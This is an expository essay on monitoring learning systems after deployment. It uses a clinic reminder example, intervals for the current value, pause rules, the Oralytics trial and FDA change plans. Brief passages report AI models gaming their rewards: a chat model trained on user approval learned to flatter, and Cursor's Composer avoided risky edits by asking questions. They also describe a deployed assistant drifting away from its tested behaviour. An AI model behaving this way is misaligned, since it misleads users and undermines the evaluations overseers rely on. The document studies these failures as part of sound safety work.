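Patients have a week to collect their medicine, so the clinic learns about successes sooner than failures. Suppose it sends 100 messages a day and everyone who collects does so on the day of the message. Before the drop, the record gains 78 successes and 22 failures a day. During the first week after the drop to 0.55, it gains 55 successes a day but still gains 22 failures, which come from messages sent a week earlier. The success rate among new entries is therefore 55/77, or 0.71, comfortably above the floor.

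*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for a similar monitor, that late results slow detection but don't cause extra false alarms if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. The clinic's delays are related to the outcome, but it can fix this by waiting the full week for every patient and entering results in the order it sent the messages. The floor test that needs 560 outcomes then raises its alarm after about 1,260 patients, because the clinic messages another 700 while it waits for the last of those outcomes.

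Some outcomes never arrive, for example when a patient uses a different pharmacy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives every outcome an arrival time, which can be infinite, and lets the monitor use only the outcomes that have arrived. If patients with missing outcomes differ from the others, waiting longer doesn't help, and the clinic has to follow up a random sample of those patients.

Predictions can stand in for some missing outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few checked outcomes with many predicted ones. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of unchecked patients collected their medicine. Among checked patients it predicted 72%, but only 66% did, so it overestimated by 6 percentage points. Subtracting those 6 points from 70% gives an estimate of 64%. A poor prediction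 model makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the checked patients are a random sample.

In their tests, the monitor got one checked and 15 unchecked examples at each step. When images gradually became noisier, the average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Schirmer and colleagues' method raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, harder questions began at step 200 and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

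The predictions therefore saved 30 to 40 steps. In the language-model test, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit, and collecting enough evidence after that took over 200 more. Most of these experiments also allowed a fairly high chance of a false alarm, 25%.

### Regret when the best choice changes

A learning system can also adapt to new conditions without waiting for an alarm, but ordinary regret, which compares the system with the best fixed choice, may not show whether it does. Suppose the friendly wording succeeds with probability 0.80 and the formal one with probability 0.60 for the first 5,000 patients, and the two rates swap for the next 5,000. Either wording used throughout would average 0.70, so a system that sends everyone the friendly wording has no regret, even though its success probability is 0.60 for the last 5,000 patients.

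*Dynamic regret* compares each patient's policy with the best one for that patient:

(V₁* − V₁) + (V₂* − V₂) + … + (V_T* − V_T)

where Vₖ* is the best available value in episode k. In the example, this is 5,000 × 0.20 = 1,000.

If the clinic knew when conditions changed, it could restart the learning each time. If three changes divided the run into four equal parts, the hypothetical regret limit of 2√T would give each part a regret of at most 2√2,500 = 100. The total regret would be at most 400 instead of 200, and the average gap at most 0.04 instead of 0.02.

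Gradual change is harder to handle. Suppose the clinic restarts learning every W patients, and its guarantee of 2√W against the best fixed wording holds within each period even if success rates drift. Over T patients, learning from scratch T/W times then adds at most 2T/√W to dynamic regret. Keeping the benchmark wording fixed within each period, instead of using the best wording for each patient, adds at most another 2BW, where B is the total amount by which success rates drift over the run. Longer periods reduce the first term but increase the second. For 10,000 patients and a total drift of 0.20, the limit on dynamic regret is lowest, at about 1,030, when each period has about 850 patients.

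That is an average gap of 0.10, as large as the old reminder's gap when the best wording succeeds with probability 0.80. If the drift continues at the same pace, a longer run doesn't reduce this average, because what the system learns goes out of date as fast as it learns it.

Like ordinary regret, dynamic regret is a sum over the whole run, so a low total doesn't limit the gap today. Most of the loss is likely to come just after each change, when the system is still acting on outdated results, and the manager can't tell from the bound whether a change has just happened.

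Monitoring outcomes also can't detect improvement in a wording the system no longer sends. If that wording's success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while the system keeps sending one that succeeds at a rate of 0.80, the gap grows from zero to 0.15, but the monitored success rate stays at 0.80. Only continued exploration would find the improvement, so successive elimination would miss it permanently. A manager who cares about the floor can ignore the missed improvement.

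### Monitors that learn after deployment

A monitor can go out of date too. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors for robot arms controlled by a neural network that follows written instructions. The monitor uses signals from inside that network to predict a failure before the episode ends. Its score is how often a failed episode gets a higher peak warning than a successful one at the same task, with 0.5 being chance. On recordings from real robots, a fixed monitor's score fell from 0.62 to 0.536 when the task and the controlling network's version both changed.

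The learning monitor, SFF, relearns only the 130 adjustable numbers in the last layer of its own network. After each episode, it refits them to all the outcomes so far, giving slightly more weight to recent ones. It also pulls them towards their original values, which keeps it close to the original monitor while it has few outcomes to learn from.

SFF also adjusts its alarm threshold, but only after successful episodes, since only those can produce false alarms. With a target of one false alarm in ten successes, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so these changes cancel out at the target rate. When Jadhav and colleagues adjusted the threshold after every episode, correct alarms also raised it. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor caught only 29% of failures this way, compared with 94% under the success-only rule.

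SFF scored higher than the fixed monitor on four of five simulated test sets, by 0.02 to 0.05. On 434 recorded runs of real robots, SFF's average score after a switch was 0.656, compared with 0.536 for the fixed monitor. Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the fixed monitor 0.51. A clinic whose conditions changed every ten patients would therefore gain nothing from such a monitor.

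Learning also lowered the score when conditions stayed the same. On the first real task, before any switch, SFF scored 0.56 and the fixed monitor 0.62. The theoretical limit on false alarms again applies only to the cumulative rate, which is within 21/N of the target after N successes, or within about 0.02 after 1,000. In simulations, the overall false-alarm rate was between 0.082 and 0.089, but it was between 0.19 and 0.37 in the conditions where the monitor worked worst, when the lighting and the objects changed together.

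Jadhav and colleagues replayed recordings, so no alarm stopped a robot. In live use, no one can observe whether a stopped episode would have failed, so the monitor loses an outcome it needs to learn from. The robots' policies were also fixed between switches, so the results don't show how well SFF would follow a policy that changes after every episode. SFF predicts which episodes will fail, so the clinic would still need a separate test of the current value against its floor.

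Certificates can also go out of date. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a learned danger score that should not rise on average as a robot moves. If the score meets this condition, its starting value puts an upper limit on the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe state. Much like Timans and colleagues' test, the monitor bets that the score will rise and raises an alarm when its winnings grow too large. One setting controls how easily it reacts early in an episode. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if early alarms are made harder to trigger. Making them easier to trigger detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

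The guarantee covers one episode at a time, so with a 5% failure probability a robot could have 500 false alarms in 10,000 episodes. An alarm means the data no longer support the certificate, but the robot may still be safe. In a test with a robot policy, the monitor triggered a preset intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe episodes and took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The monitor can respond this quickly because the danger score changes at every step, whereas the clinic has to wait for its patients to visit the pharmacy.

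## Choosing to continue, track or pause

Suppose the clinic has a valid interval for the current value before each patient's turn, with lower end L and upper end U. It can compare this interval with its floor of 0.65:

1. If L is at or above 0.65, it continues.
2. If U is below 0.65, it pauses.
3. If the floor lies inside the interval, it tracks. A limited number of patients get the system's messages, everyone else gets the old reminder, and staff check the results closely.

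Medical researchers use a similar rule. The trial protocol *Non-inferiority of short-term urethral catheterization following fistula repair surgery* compares removing a catheter after seven days with leaving it in for longer. The researchers will accept up to 10 percentage points more failed repairs with the shorter treatment. They will call it non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for the difference is below 10 points, and inferior if the whole interval is above. If the interval includes 10 points, the result is inconclusive, but the clinic still has to decide when to remove the next patient's catheter.

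If the intervals are correct for all patients together with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the clinic never continues while the current value is below the floor, because the value is at least L. It also never pauses while the value is at or above the floor, because the value is at most U. A separate 95% interval each day would not guarantee this. The interval must also describe the policy that the next patient will get, so updating the policy after computing the interval can invalidate the decision.

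The guarantee doesn't limit how long the clinic tracks a system. A new system's interval runs from 0 to 1, so the clinic starts by tracking it. With the tuned confidence sequences used for monitoring, the interval's lower end rises above the floor after about 100 outcomes for an unchanged policy with a value of 0.80. This takes about 920 outcomes at a value of 0.70 and about 23,000 at 0.66, which is more than the clinic will ever have. The clinic therefore also needs to limit how long it tracks, and to go back to the old reminder when it reaches that limit.

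### What tracking can cost

Patients can still come to harm during tracking, because the clinic is using a policy that may be below the floor. Suppose it gives the system's messages to 50 patients and waits for their results. The old reminder would be expected to succeed with 35 of them, and no policy can do worse than zero, so the expected loss against the baseline is at most

50 × 0.70 = 35 successes

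This limit doesn't depend on the interval, so it holds even in the 5% of deployments where the interval is wrong. If the interval is correct and runs from 0.58 to 0.81, the loss is at most 50 × (0.70 − 0.58) = 6.

A cap on the number of patients is especially useful when results arrive late. If a clinic sent everyone the system's messages, at 100 a day, and each result took a week to arrive, it would have 700 results outstanding and could lose up to 490 expected successes before it knew anything was wrong.

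The cap applies to each round of tracking, so ten rounds could in theory lose 350 successes. But a policy that never works would fail all 50 times in the first round, and the clinic would stop there. A moderately bad policy is more likely to last. If its value is 0.55, the clinic needs about 230 outcomes to show it is below the floor, which takes five rounds and loses about 35 successes.

These figures count only missed collections, so they give no upper limit on the harm from wrong insulin doses. The clinic therefore shouldn't track an insulin system by trying its doses on 50 patients.

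### Three ways to pause

"Pause" can mean freezing the policy, returning to the baseline or switching the service off.

| Pause | Next patients get | Cost | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | The present policy, with no more updates | Any shortfall of that policy continues, and later improvements are lost | Outcomes from one unchanged policy |
| Return to the baseline | The old reminder | The system's advantage, if it had one (0.10 per patient for a policy worth 0.80) | Outcomes from the old reminder only |
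| Switch off | No message | Up to 0.70 per patient against the baseline | No outcomes from any message |

Freezing makes sense when the present policy looks sound but its next updates are suspect, for example because a fault has corrupted the record. It also makes measurement much easier. It is the wrong response when U is below the floor, because patients would keep getting a policy the clinic has just found too weak.

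The clinic could also restore an earlier version. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions, lists this as a response to worsening signals, along with freezing learning, restricting the conditions of use and requiring human review. An earlier version is a safe choice only if the clinic has enough results from it and conditions haven't changed. If the clinic picks the version with the best past results, it may pick one that did well by chance.

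If the upper end of the interval is below the floor, the natural response for the messaging clinic is to return to the baseline, the old reminder. Switching reminders off is better if the old one has the same fault, for example if both go to the wrong phone numbers. Switching off loses the most successes because patients who would have responded to either message get neither, although some will collect their medicine anyway.

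### How a pause can become permanent

Suppose the interval is 0.58 to 0.81, and a cautious manager pauses the system and sends everyone the old reminder until the lower end reaches 0.65. Results from the old reminder can't narrow the interval, so the lower end will still be 0.58 after 5,000 more patients, and the system can never meet the manager's condition for restarting.

The uncertainty may even grow. If patients' responses could shift the policy's value by up to 0.01 a month, then after six months the clinic can only say that the value is between 0.52 and 0.87.

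Treating a small number of patients under the policy would avoid this. If the policy's true success rate is 0.78, about 140 new outcomes would normally put the lower end of the interval above the floor. At five patients a day, that takes four weeks, plus a week for the last results. If the true rate is only 0.60, those 140 patients would have about 14 fewer successes. If it is 0.78, a permanent pause would lose 400 successes over 5,000 patients.

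In Steier's example of a small simulated maze, a learned policy fails a check on the relevance of the data despite 5,000 recorded episodes. It fails because a random policy generated those episodes and rarely went where the learned policy would go. The learned policy passes after 200 more episodes, most of them run with the learned policy itself.

Organisations can make this mistake without any formal rule. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect. People who overrate an option keep using it and discover their error, while people who underrate it stop using it and never find out. Suppose many clinics each try a message that succeeds 70% of the time on ten patients, and drop it for good after five or fewer successes. About 15% of clinics drop it, with an average estimated success rate of 46%. The others keep using it and eventually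 learn the true rate. The average estimate across all clinics is then about 66%, even though every clinic recorded its results correctly.

Using a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it reduces the bias, but Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that some bias remains. The clinic should therefore base its decision on an interval that stays valid as exposure changes, since the average result alone can mislead. Keeping a disappointing option in use also has a drawback, as Denrell and March point out, because some options that look bad are bad.

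If the clinic instead pauses because the interval's upper end is below the floor, it has good evidence against that particular policy, and more patients shouldn't get it unless conditions change. If engineers replace the policy, the new one starts with its own interval, so the clinic begins by tracking it.

### When the expected value and the floor disagree

The interval is again 0.58 to 0.81. The manager believes that there is a 20% chance that the policy is worth 0.60 and an 80% chance that it is worth 0.78. Its expected value is

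0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.744

This is better than the baseline's 0.70, so a manager who wants to maximize expected successes continues. Under the floor rule, the clinic tracks because 0.65 is inside the interval.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that when a decision can't wait, people should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain the estimate. In their example, a traveller has to catch a train and can take a bus that arrives in time on 70% of trips or another that does so on 67%. The data can't establish which bus is better, but the traveller has to take one and should choose the one with the 70% record.

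Vickers and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which doctors who waited for proof of a model's benefit would go on doing unnecessary biopsies. The model, which helps decide who needs a prostate biopsy, would spare a net 9 patients in 100 the procedure. In a study of 600 patients, the interval for its benefit just includes zero at the usual risk threshold. At a somewhat lower threshold, the study would need about 12,000 patients to show a benefit reliably. Even if the interval included substantial harm, Vickers and colleagues would use the model and collect more data.

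The clinic faces the same choice with every patient. If it tracks during a week with 700 patients, 50 get the system's message and 650 get the old reminder. Under the manager's beliefs, tracking yields about 29 fewer expected successes than continuing (650 × 0.044). But if the policy's true value is 0.60, tracking loses 5 successes that week, compared with 70 if the clinic continues.

The main weakness of the expectation rule is that it depends on the manager's beliefs. If the interval is centred on the observed success rate, that rate is 0.695. A policy worth 0.60 is almost exactly as likely to produce this result as one worth 0.78, so the 80% comes entirely from what the manager believed beforehand. A manager who started at even odds would stay there, with an expected value of 0.69, and would go back to the old reminder. The rule favours going back once the chance of the lower value reaches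 44%.

Good prior evidence could justify the 80%, for example if the same system had worked well at four of five similar clinics. But the 80% could also come from the vendor, or from a manager who chose the system and wants it to succeed. With the floor rule, two people who disagree about the system's prospects reach the same decision from the same data. They can also agree on the floor before they know whom it will favour.

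The floor may also reflect harms that the success rate doesn't measure. For example, a clinic may not be able to win back patients who stop trusting its messages, or a contract may set a minimum standard that the clinic would breach. Vickers and colleagues would include such harms in the expected benefit. If serving a patient below the floor does extra harm worth c successes, continuing has an average advantage of 0.044 − 0.20c per patient, which falls to zero at c = 0.22. A manager who thinks the extra harm is larger than that should not continue under either rule, but one who can't name any extra harm has little reason to give up the 29 successes.

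The rules can also disagree in the other direction. If the interval is 0.66 to 0.69, the clinic continues under the floor rule, even though the old reminder performs better than any value in the interval. The floor protects patients from unacceptable performance, but clearing it is a poor reason to keep a system. Steier would instead compare the interval with the existing policy's value, and deploy a new policy only if the interval is narrow and lies above that value. For the clinic, this would mean raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.70.

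Drug developers sometimes combine beliefs with a required level of confidence. *Adaptive Biomarker‐Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials* describes a rule that gives a "Go" if the response rate is likely enough to exceed a minimum, a "No Go" if it is too unlikely to exceed a higher target, and a "Consider" otherwise. Under the manager's beliefs, the policy has an 80% chance of exceeding a minimum of 0.65. That is a "Go" if the clinic requires 75% confidence and a "Consider" if it requires 90%, provided the policy is also likely enough to exceed the target.

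For hay fever tablets, the expectation rule seems better to me when the prior evidence is good, because the possible loss is small and the clinic can reverse the decision within a week. Without such evidence, tracking is worthwhile despite its drawbacks. For insulin, expected value should only decide between options that meet the floor.

### What the results are worth to later patients

Comparing only the next patient's prospects can undervalue a trial. Suppose the manager thinks the policy's success rate is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.78, and 5,000 patients remain. The expected rate of 0.69 is slightly below the baseline, so giving the policy to 50 patients loses half a success on average.

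The clinic then adopts the policy if at least 36 of the 50 collect their medicine. This happens 88% of the time if the policy is worth 0.78, and 5% of the time if it is worth 0.60. The average gain for each of the 4,950 later patients is

0.5 × 0.88 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.033

or about 160 successes in total, ignoring the week's wait. A manager who counts later patients should therefore run the trial even though the old reminder looks better today. The 50 patients in the trial bear the risk for the others, which is easier to justify when the most they can lose is a reminder that works.

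Economists have studied similar decisions about new technology. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* (Cipriano and Weber, 2017) describes a result by McCardle for a decision-maker who can pay for more information. The best strategy is to adopt the technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, reject it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gather information in between. The thresholds get closer together as uncertainty falls. Unlike the clinic's floor, they also depend on how much the information is worth. With only ten patients left, a trial would hardly be worth its cost, but the clinic would still track under the floor rule.

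Cipriano and Weber add that it is usually best to delay paying for information until it is likely enough to change the decision. In their example, a health service screens 50-year-olds for hepatitis C, which is about 11% less common in each successive birth year. The service might screen for several more years before paying for a new prevalence study. Similarly, if the clinic's interval is 0.76 to 0.84, phoning every patient to confirm the result would be a waste. But routine monitoring can't be delayed in the same way, because a learning system can get worse suddenly.

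Health economists also distinguish between approving a treatment while research continues and offering it only within research. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial on valuing further data, says that offering it only within research may be better if adoption has large unrecoverable costs or would be hard to reverse. Patients outside the research then get no benefit from the treatment until the results arrive. The messaging clinic can change its software back in minutes, so this argument for restricting use is weak there. It would be much stronger if the clinic had to dismiss its reminder staff first.

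### Whether a deployed system should ever stop learning

Pausing conflicts with a recent argument that many deployed systems should never stop learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, consider systems that still get a usable reward signal after deployment but are too limited to find or represent the best policy. These systems' own actions alter the world, outside conditions shift, their operators' goals change, and situations arise that nobody trained them for. A fixed policy then improves with each retraining and gets worse in between, while a system that keeps learning can adapt without waiting for a person to notice the change.

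The paper demonstrates the problem with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while the learning one keeps working. The paper also cites commercial results. After online learning, Cursor's Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learned from live results how to match drivers with passengers, and it brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

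The commercial results show that learning from live use can be very valuable, but not how much of the gain would have remained if the companies had frozen the improved versions and updated them less often. Lyft tested its system by alternating between policies before using it everywhere.

Behdin and colleagues recommend continual testing and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Their argument against settling on one policy for good is therefore compatible with a temporary return to the baseline. They also suggest that practitioners ask whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. For a clinic with two wordings it is probably none of these, so the clinic has little need to update after every patient.

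Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also requires a trustworthy reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers of a chat model in public use tried to predict users' approval. The predictions agreed well with their other measure of quality, but were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so training on approval rewarded flattery. Users also rarely approved of clarifying questions, so training on approval favoured long answers over useful questions.

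Cursor's Composer failed in nearly the opposite way. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. They noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. They argue that live use makes this kind of behaviour easier to catch, since real users complain. But that helps only if someone monitors something other than the reward, because an interval computed from the reward would have risen as the behaviour spread, and the decision under the three-way rule would have been to continue.

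The case for freezing is strongest for systems whose safety depends on extensive testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users. Many people who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, and its test results no longer describe how it behaves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could cause such a change by feeding the system misleading data.

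*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of certification the biggest drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of the added computation. A released model accumulates test results, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact version. The clinic may need only a few hundred text messages to compute a new interval, but repeating all the tests after every update could be impossible for a general-purpose model.

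A system's behaviour can still change when its model is frozen, though. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan (2026) gives language models with fixed internal numbers an external memory of rules drawn from past successes, failures and corrections. Their success rates rise as the memory grows. People can read these rules and delete a bad one, which is much harder with changes inside the model. But a new rule still changes the policy, so the old certificate may no longer apply. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, count external memory as a form of continual learning. They propose simulating long use and stopping the learning at regular intervals to measure how the system has changed. They also propose building in circuit-breakers that can pause or undo the learning.

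The clinic can keep learning and still have a fixed policy to measure if it lets the system learn in the background and releases a new policy only once every 1,000 patients. If it divides a total failure probability of 0.05 among ten releases, 1,000 outcomes are enough to estimate each policy's value to within about 0.06. A policy with a value of 0.71 or more would then usually clear the floor before its replacement arrives. However, an improvement found at a random moment waits for 500 patients on average, which loses 50 successes if it would add 0.10 successes per patient. Each release also has to start in tracking, and the cautious first rounds use up part of its 1,000 patients. With only two wordings, monitoring each wording separately is still the better solution.

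## How hospitals, regulators and AI companies handle systems that learn in use

A clinic with a valid interval for the current value could use it to decide whether to continue, track or pause a system. The organisations in this section rely mostly on limiting what a system may do, checking that the software is working, testing new versions before release, and stepping in after complaints or incidents. None of the accounts below includes a bound on the current value.

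| Case | What people measure | Who can stop it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics, a toothbrushing trial | Brushing time, messages sent, software faults | Trial staff and engineers | A saved schedule or a coin toss |
| Medical devices under US rules | Results of tests agreed in advance | The manufacturer and the regulator | The version already in use |
| High-risk systems under EU rules | Performance throughout the system's life | The provider, the user and the authorities | Left to the provider |
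| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Test scores, user ratings, testers' opinions | OpenAI | An earlier version |
| Cursor's coding models | Responses to suggested edits, test results | Cursor | The version already in use |
| OpenAI's training runs, 2026 | Attempts to get around restrictions | OpenAI | No training |

### A toothbrushing trial

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first full trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days and used an electric toothbrush that reported how they brushed. Twice a day, shortly before the patient's usual brushing time, a learning algorithm decided whether to send an encouraging message.

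The outcome was the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds of pressing too hard, capped at 180. The algorithm's reward differed slightly because it included a penalty for sending messages too often. Trella, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) that people may start to ignore messages if they get too many. The penalty applied to each message once a patient had recently received one at more than about 80% of opportunities, or about 50% for patients who were already brushing well.

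The algorithm used a version of Thompson sampling, so it chose partly at random whether to send a message. It predicted the benefit of a message from the time of day, the patient's recent brushing, the number of recent messages and whether the patient had opened the app the day before. All patients shared one model, because 140 decisions per patient are too few to learn much about each person separately. Sharing a model made little difference in simulations based on the trial's data, where brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models.

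The algorithm updated its model every Sunday at 4:04 in the morning. The researchers had also simulated daily updates before the trial and found little difference. Weekly updates also keep the policy the same for a whole week, which lets people measure it.

### Limits on the algorithm's choices

As its estimates become more certain, ordinary Thompson sampling can almost stop trying one of the options. The Oralytics algorithm avoided this by keeping the probability of sending a message between 0.2 and 0.8. *reBandit* (2024) describes the same limits for MiWaves, an app that aims to help young adults use less cannabis.

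For the messaging clinic with wordings worth 0.80 and 0.60, these limits would keep the current value between

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76

whatever the system learned. This is a per-episode guarantee with no failure probability, although the clinic would need to know both success rates to calculate it. It is also expensive. A system stuck on the worse wording would gain 0.04 per patient from the limits, but one that had correctly identified the better wording would lose 0.04 per patient, or 400 successes over 10,000 patients.

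The limits are mainly there for the data they produce. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that they help researchers answer scientific questions after the trial and improve the next version. Since every action has a probability of at least 0.2, no result needs a weight above five when researchers reweight the record to evaluate another policy. The limits also prevent the system from settling permanently on a bad option after an unlucky start.

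The same paper's claim that an online algorithm can be validated only after the trial seems too strong, because confidence sequences for reweighted results can be updated during a trial, and Oralytics recorded the probabilities needed to calculate them. A better objection to validating during the trial is that it was small. The two largest faults affected 23 and 24 patients, so roughly 24 people were probably taking part at a time, giving about 340 decisions a week. One patient's result typically varied by about 62 seconds from one occasion to the next. Even an ordinary 95% interval, planned for a single look, would therefore have had a margin of about 7 seconds either side of the week's average, compared with an average of 69 seconds over the trial.

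Comparing brushing with and without messages is even harder. If half the decisions led to a message, a week's data would estimate the difference to within about 13 seconds, and all the trial's usable data to within about 2.4 seconds. A weekly interval could have revealed a sharp drop in brushing, but probably not a policy that was slightly worse than sending messages at random.

### What the monitors looked for

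Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe the monitoring of both apps. They sort problems into three levels:

1. Red problems affect patients or make the data useless, for example when somebody gets far too many messages. Staff have to deal with them immediately.
2. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions in the normal way, for example when toothbrush data doesn't arrive. They are less urgent if a fallback is working.
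3. Green problems need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

In Oralytics, the software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault. Staff also checked a dashboard every day and contacted the engineers if a patient had received too many or too few messages. MiWaves automated this check and sent staff a daily summary of the algorithm's decisions over the previous week. Neither trial found an unreasonable number of messages or a probability outside the limits.

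The monitors checked for software faults, not bad policies. Trella and colleagues define a failure of learning as a technical one, such as malformed data, and explicitly exclude poor starting estimates and changes in the patients. The monitors would not have flagged an algorithm that ran perfectly but had learned to send its messages at the wrong times.

This is defensible for toothbrushing. The researchers assumed that a message can't make the next brushing session worse, though too many messages may make later ones less effective. The worst likely result of a bad policy was that patients would be annoyed and brush no better than before. An insulin system with the same monitoring could harm many patients while passing every software check.

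The choice of outcome would also limit what a better monitor could detect. The algorithm's reward in MiWaves was based on participants' engagement with the app, not on lower cannabis use. A valid interval for the current value of that reward would estimate how engaged participants were, and the researchers would need a separate measure of whether the app was helping participants.

### Fallbacks and what went wrong

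Every morning, the Oralytics algorithm prepared a 70-day schedule of decisions about whether to send messages and sent it to each patient's phone. The first day's decisions used the latest data. Those for the rest of the first two weeks used the most recent brushing data and assumed that the patient had not opened the app. After that, the probability of sending a message was 0.5 at each decision. If the connection failed, the phone continued with the last schedule it had received, so the decisions became less personalized the longer the connection was down.

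The trial had two other fallbacks. If the algorithm couldn't prepare a schedule, the system tossed a coin for each decision. If data was missing or malformed, the system stored it but left it out of the next update.

The trial used all three. The algorithm's server went down for two days in November 2023 and two days in January 2024, and the phones used their saved schedules. The algorithm failed to read its database three times. For eight days in total, data about one patient's use of the app didn't arrive. Adding up the patients affected on each day in Trella and colleagues' list gives 109 patient-days, about 2% of the trial.

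The list doesn't include every problem. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that few patients had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that collected its output hadn't waited long enough and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. Another fault saved seven patients' data incorrectly, so the researchers could include only 72 of the 79 patients in their analysis.

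MiWaves ran in spring 2024 with 122 participants, for 30 days each. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive that information. Its list of participants no longer matched the staff's, and one participant got the decision meant for another. The server also ran short of memory twice, which crashed the algorithm and its database. The team then added a low-memory alarm. It later went off once, and they added more memory.

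Unlike the baseline in conservative exploration, whose value is known from long experience, the coin toss became the fallback before anyone had established how well random messages worked. That was acceptable because both options were safe, and so was any mixture of them, but a coin toss between two insulin doses would not be safe.

### Why a trial can't simply change its algorithm

The learning algorithm is part of the treatment that researchers test in a trial. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues explain in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) that researchers usually may not change the algorithm's logic once the trial has started, because nobody could then say exactly which treatment had produced the results. The algorithm may update its estimates by the rules in the trial's protocol, but researchers who dislike the results shouldn't adjust those rules in response.

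A pause for poor performance therefore has to be in the protocol from the start. The protocol could state the minimum acceptable performance, the method for computing the interval and the policy that takes over during a pause. This would make the trial more predictable, because staff would otherwise have to improvise if performance collapsed.

Developers can still correct faults in the code while a study is running. During the MiWaves pilot, they found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They fixed the fault, tested the new version and put it into use under a new version number, so that analysts could tell which code had made each decision. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend storing the exact data available at the time of each decision. In HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, step counts that arrived late overwrote the estimates the algorithm had used,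 so researchers could not reconstruct some of its decisions. An interval computed from such a record might describe a policy that was never used.

After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything. They picked 16 kinds of situation and, for each, simulated the trial 500 times with messages having no effect in that situation. They then compared the algorithm's predictions in the simulations with its predictions in the real trial.

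The real algorithm had come to favour evening messages more strongly than chance would explain for patients who had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning messages were ineffective for engaged patients who already brushed well. But the apparent benefit of morning messages for patients who brushed poorly and had received more messages looked much like the result of chance. The algorithm had therefore learned some real differences, although the analysis doesn't estimate how many seconds of brushing its final policy gained over deciding by coin toss.

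### Medical devices in the United States

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review significant changes to the device. Through a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA can authorise certain changes in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

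The guidance asks the company for a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For development, testing and release, the plan covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The company shouldn't release a version that fails its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, and versions that differ from one hospital to another.

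For example, the FDA might let a company recalibrate an insulin-dosing program every month, provided that each version passes the agreed tests. That permission wouldn't cover treating children if the FDA had authorised the program only for adults. The company decides whether a version passes, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm.

This arrangement is the closest in this section to a certificate. If a company tests a fixed version on enough new patients, the result can give a lower bound on that version's value before anyone else uses it. But the guidance doesn't require a particular kind of bound, so the protection depends on the pass mark.

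If each new version is allowed to be up to 0.02 worse than the one it replaces, eight updates could take a success rate from 0.80 to 0.64 without a failed test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised, or with a fixed minimum success rate, would prevent this.

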